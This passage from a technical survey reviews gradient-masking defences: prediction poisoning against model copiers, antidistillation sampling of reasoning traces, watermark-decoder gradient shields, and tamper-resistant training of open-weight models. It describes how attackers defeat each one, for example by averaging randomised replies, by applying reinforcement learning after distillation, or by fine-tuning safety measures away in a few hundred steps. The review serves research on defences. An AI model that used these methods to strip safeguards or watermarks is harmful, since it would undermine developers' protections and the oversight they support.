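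Certified accuracy shouldn't be compared directly with accuracy under attack. At a distance of 3, DRIFT kept 27.45% accuracy under attack on a similar classifier, compared with the certified 20%. DRIFT isn't necessarily more robust, because a better attack could lower its figure, whereas the certified one holds against any attack within that distance. Guesmi and Shafique themselves say that the two kinds of figure are not equivalent.

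When a model has no useful guarantee of robustness, the best evidence is an accuracy score that many people have tried to lower. RobustBench is a public leaderboard of such scores. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covers more than 120 defended models and lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best known estimate. If another attack has produced a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, the lower figure is the one to use. RobustBench also flags a model when Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks, since this suggests masking.

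The strongest models in Croce and Hein's 2020 survey used adversarial training or variations of it. The best one on CIFAR-10, which also used extra training data, kept 59.53% accuracy under attack with a limit of 8/255. In 2025, Mahmood and colleagues cited 70.69% on CIFAR-10 for one of the most recent leading defences. A model at that level still gets about three photos in ten wrong under attack, including those it gets wrong without one. On ImageNet, which is harder, an adversarially trained model in the same 2020 survey classified 63.4% of ordinary photos correctly, but only 27.6% under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255.

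## Gradient masking used to protect weights and watermarks

Researchers have also tried to spoil the gradients that people need to copy a model, remove its watermark or retrain it for harmful uses. All three attacks involve training a network, so the attacker needs a gradient with respect to that network's weights, not just with respect to one input. As with adversarial examples, the protection fails if the attacker can get a usable gradient from another source.

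### Answers that mislead a copier

A copier who distils a classifier trains a new model to reproduce the probabilities it returns. For each picture, the training step is proportional to

Σᵢ yᵢ ∇_θ log fᵢ(x)

Here yᵢ is the probability that the owner's service returned for class i, fᵢ(x) is the probability from the copier's model, and θ is the copier's weights. Each class contributes its own direction to the gradient, scaled by the owner's probability for that class. The copier computes this gradient correctly, but the owner can choose probabilities that make it point in the wrong direction.

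Prediction poisoning, which Orekondy and colleagues introduced, makes small changes to the probabilities to turn the copier's step as far as possible from its original direction. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, note that this is slow because the amount of computation grows with the number of classes. Their own method, gradient redirection, picks a direction z and pushes the copier's weights along it:

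maximise Σᵢ ỹᵢvᵢ, subject to Σᵢ |ỹᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε

The altered probabilities ỹᵢ must still add up to 1, with none below zero. The value vᵢ measures how far training on class i would move the copier's weights along z, and ε limits the total change. The best solution moves probability from the classes with the lowest v to the class with the highest.

Suppose the true probabilities are 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck", and the values of v are 1, 3 and −2. With ε = 0.2, the owner can move 0.1 from "truck" to "dog" and return 0.7, 0.3 and 0. This increases the push along z from 1.1 to 1.6, while "cat" remains the top answer.

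The owner can't see the copier's model, so they have to calculate v on a stand-in. Mazeika and colleagues prove that their solution is the best possible for the stand-in, and show by experiment that the effect carries over to the copier's model. They trained the stand-in on all of the copier's queries, which a real service would have to separate from those of other users.

The table shows the copier's error rate when its queries resembled the owner's training photos. In the third and fourth columns, the defence added one percentage point to the owner's error. In the last two columns, the defence instead kept the average total change to the probabilities within a limit.

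| Owner's classifier | No defence | Prediction poisoning, 1 point | Redirection, 1 point | Redirection, change of 0.1 | Redirection, change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.0% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 9.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.5% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.5% | 44.1% |
| CUB200 (birds) | 40.3% | 49.6% | 54.1% | 41.8% | 55.6% |

Even with redirection, the CIFAR-10 copy was correct about 84% of the time. The last two columns also show that stronger protection requires larger changes to the probabilities, which the owner's error rate doesn't measure. A change of 0.1 moves 5% of the probability between classes, and it raised the copier's error by at most 1.5 points. The larger effects required a change of about 0.5, which moves a quarter of the probability. Mazeika and colleagues describe the trade-off as small, but customers who use the probabilities to judge the model's confidence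 would probably disagree.

A copier can respond by keeping only the top answer. In the example above, the copier would then learn "cat", just as without the defence. *Decoder Gradient Shield* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2025), whose own method appears below, says that such defences can't withstand copying from top answers alone. Mazeika and colleagues tested this response and consider their defence robust, because copiers who used only top answers usually had a higher error than those who used the altered probabilities. But those who used only top answers already had a higher error under the mildest settings, and they kept their accuracy better when the owner altered the probabilities more.

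Most of that loss therefore seems to come from discarding the probabilities. An owner could impose the same loss by returning only top answers, so the benefit of redirection is that customers still receive some probabilities, though distorted ones. The loss can also be small. In one of Yang and colleagues' DeepTracer tests, a copy trained on top answers was slightly more accurate than one trained on the full probabilities.

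Redirection can also plant a watermark in the copy. Mazeika and colleagues steered a copier's model to give an unusually high probability to a chosen class for one secret picture, which the copier had never sent as a query. They had direct access to the copier's network in this test, so the result shows only that the idea can work under ideal conditions.

### Reasoning that teaches badly

A language model's step-by-step reasoning is valuable training material for a rival. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the owner's model picks its words so that a student learns less from them. The owner uses a small stand-in for the student, called a proxy, and proceeds as follows:

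1. Compute the gradient g of the proxy's error on a task such as maths.
2. Make a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved slightly along g, which makes it worse at maths.
3. For every possible next token, compare the probabilities from the two proxies.
4. Favour tokens that the worsened proxy is more likely to produce.

The comparison in the third step is

Δ = [log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ)] / ε

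where θ is the proxy's weights and ε is a very small number. A high Δ means that learning to produce this token would tend to move the proxy towards its worse version. The owner multiplies the token's normal probability by exp(λΔ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, with λ setting the strength of the poison. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, and λΔ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the second rises to about 40%.

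Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion weights, a proxy with 3 billion and a student of similar size from a different family. The teacher still answered 70% of the test questions correctly while producing reasoning that left the student worse than before it was trained. When they tried to do the same damage by making the teacher's word choice more random, the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

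Accuracy measures only the final answer, so it misses damage to the reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling sometimes made a model switch to another language midway through reasoning about an English question. Such reasoning would be much less useful to a customer who wants to check how the model reached its answer, and the switch could alert a copier to the poison. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to make the poison harder to notice by changing only a few influential parts of the reasoning.

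*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the model's reasoning without changing how the model chooses its words, so the model is as likely as before to reach the right answer. The paper reports that this worked against student models with up to 32 billion weights.

These defences all aim to spoil what the student learns by imitation, but a rival can continue training the student with reinforcement learning. The student attempts many problems, and training makes its correct answers more likely. The gradient comes from the student's own attempts and a check of the answers, so the owner can't poison it.

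Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested antidistillation sampling against a rival who uses reinforcement learning after distillation. They trained a student with 0.5 billion weights on a teacher's reasoning at three levels of poison, which reduced the teacher's own score by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. Right after distillation, the poisoned students did worse than an unpoisoned one. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder levels had almost caught up, and they did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone. The damage from the strongest poison lasted, but that level made the teacher so bad that a rival would have little reason to copy it.

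Their explanation is that distillation increases the number of problems a student can solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them more reliably on the first try. A student may therefore benefit from training on poisoned reasoning even if its accuracy is disappointing at first.

This result covers one small student model on maths problems, where a program can easily check the answers. The poison might last longer in fields such as legal drafting, where a rival has no easy way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Still, testing a student only immediately after distillation is a mistake, much like stopping an attack on an image classifier after ten steps.

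Several developers show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues report that student models trained on reasoning rebuilt from such summaries gained about as much after reinforcement learning as students trained on the full version. They conclude that a defence probably won't work if its outputs contain enough information to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. That is plausible for maths, but they had limited computing power, so they tested reinforcement learning after distillation only on students with at most 3 billion weights.

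### Misleading replies from a watermark decoder

Some image services add an invisible watermark to every picture they produce. A network called the decoder turns a marked picture into a logo and an unmarked picture into a blank white image. If the owner lets the public check pictures with the decoder, an attacker can use its outputs to train another network, a remover, to alter marked pictures so that the decoder returns a blank image, while keeping each picture close to the original.

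To train the remover, the attacker needs the decoder's gradient with respect to the picture, and can estimate it from the decoder's replies. The Decoder Gradient Shield of An and colleagues interferes with that estimate. When the decoder's true output Z closely matches the logo W, the service returns

Z* = W − P(Z − W)

In the simplest case, P multiplies each pixel's difference from the logo by a small positive factor. If the output doesn't match the logo, the service returns the output unchanged.

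Suppose one pixel of the logo has a brightness of 0.20, where 1 is white. The remover alters a picture, and the decoder's true output for this pixel rises to 0.21, closer to blank. With a factor of 0.01, the service returns 0.1999 instead. The pixel appears darker, so the attacker concludes that the change was a mistake. An ordinary customer still sees the logo.

If every pixel had the same factor, the attacker could reverse the gradient and continue the attack. The shield therefore uses different factors for different pixels, makes them very small, and can draw new ones at random for every query.

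An and colleagues describe the method as provable, but the proof covers only the gradient at the decoder's output. It shows that, when the output is close to the logo, the false gradient points between 90 and 180 degrees away from the true one. The gradient must then pass back through the decoder to the picture, and from there to the remover's weights. With unequal factors, the angle can change and even fall below 90 degrees, in which case the false gradient would help the attacker. The proof also doesn't show that the remover will fail to learn.

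*Decoder Gradient Shields* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2026) adds two versions that make small random changes to the decoder's input or to one of its internal layers. These changes are at right angles to the gradient of the attacker's error, so to a first approximation they don't alter that error. The derivation shows that they add an unwanted term to the attacker's gradient, but it doesn't establish a minimum size for that term. The attacker's gradient also still includes the true gradient.

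The case for the shields therefore rests on experiments. An and colleagues tested them on a model that removes rain from photos and on one that generates pictures from text. They gave the attacker the gradient, so the attacker didn't have to estimate it. With no shield, the attacker's removal error fell to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹². With any of the shields, it stayed at around 10⁻², and the owner could still read the watermark in every picture.

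The reported tests also let the attacker reverse the direction of the gradient, and the output version held up when its factors were 10⁻⁵ or smaller. But the tests don't combine this reversal with averaging over many queries. If the service draws every pixel's factor from the same range, the factors average to the same value for every pixel. An attacker could then reverse the averaged gradient and scale it up, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over random defences. The shields need to withstand this attack before an owner relies on their randomness.

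An attacker may not need the decoder's replies. An and colleagues exclude attacks that bypass the decoder from the scope of their defence. *Removing Box-Free Watermarks for Image-to-Image Models via Query-Based Reverse Engineering* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, describes an attack that uses only the image service and reports that it removed the same kind of watermark in every test. The team didn't test this attack against a shield, but a shield changes only the decoder's replies, so it should make no difference.

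An owner could also restrict access to the decoder, or return the stored logo whenever a picture is marked. An and colleagues point out that their output version returns the stored logo in this way if all its factors are zero. An attacker could still try changes to a picture and see when the logo disappears, as with the spam filter that hid its score.

### Open weights that resist retraining

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't monitor how people use it, and anyone can switch off filters that run alongside it. Some developers therefore try to build protection into the weights. Tamper-resistant training aims to make later fine-tuning on harmful material slow or destructive to the model's other abilities. One approach simulates such fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to resist it.

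The attacker here has the complete model and can compute its gradients exactly. The developer can only try to make those gradients useless for the attacker's training, without knowing what data or training settings the attacker will choose.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' claims about these methods with the results of outside tests. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In those tests, the best methods lasted only several hundred training steps, and many safety measures failed within dozens of steps.

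These figures are in different units, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. A training step usually processes several examples at once. With 32 examples per step, 300 steps would use 9,600 examples, which is within the range developers claim. A useful durability claim has to include the number of steps, the number of examples and the amount of compute.

The results also depend heavily on the attacker's training settings and data. According to Casper and colleagues, measures that seem robust to one kind of tampering can fail against another, and researchers don't yet know which combinations they need to test. As with watermarks, a defence may pass a single fine-tuning test only because the attacker chose poor settings.

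The methods that withstood repeated fine-tuning also tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Few developers publish fine-tuning tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

The UK AI Security Institute says that people can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes with dozens of examples. The survey by Casper and colleagues, published in March 2026, is slightly more favourable to the best methods, giving a figure of several hundred steps. Several of the survey's authors work at the institute, so it isn't fully independent support for the institute's view.

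### Knowledge the model never had

Tamper-resistant training usually starts with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Making that knowledge hard to reach resembles masking an image classifier's gradients, because the underlying problem remains. A developer can instead remove the material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The model's gradients then work normally, but an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge as well as do the training.

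An evaluator can sometimes tell the two apart by fine-tuning the model a little and checking which facts come back. If the model starts giving facts that weren't in the new examples, and that it couldn't have inferred from them, it must have kept those facts from its original training.

Filtering the training data has produced more durable results. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was over ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. The institute ranks filtering among the most important protections for open models, though it is partly judging its own work. Casper and colleagues cite models that resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but warn that even that much may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. How well filtering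 protects a model may therefore depend on how hard it is to obtain suitable training material, which researchers haven't established.

Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. In the studies that Casper and colleagues reviewed, it significantly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. It did less for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as producing abusive text, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses is even harder to filter out, as in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same information.

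Spoiling a model's gradients can't stop the model from using information supplied in the prompt, because that involves no training. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained without material on biological threats could answer questions about them when the prompt included a document containing the answer. Some methods for making a model forget dangerous material did stop it from using such documents, but tampering with the weights undid them.
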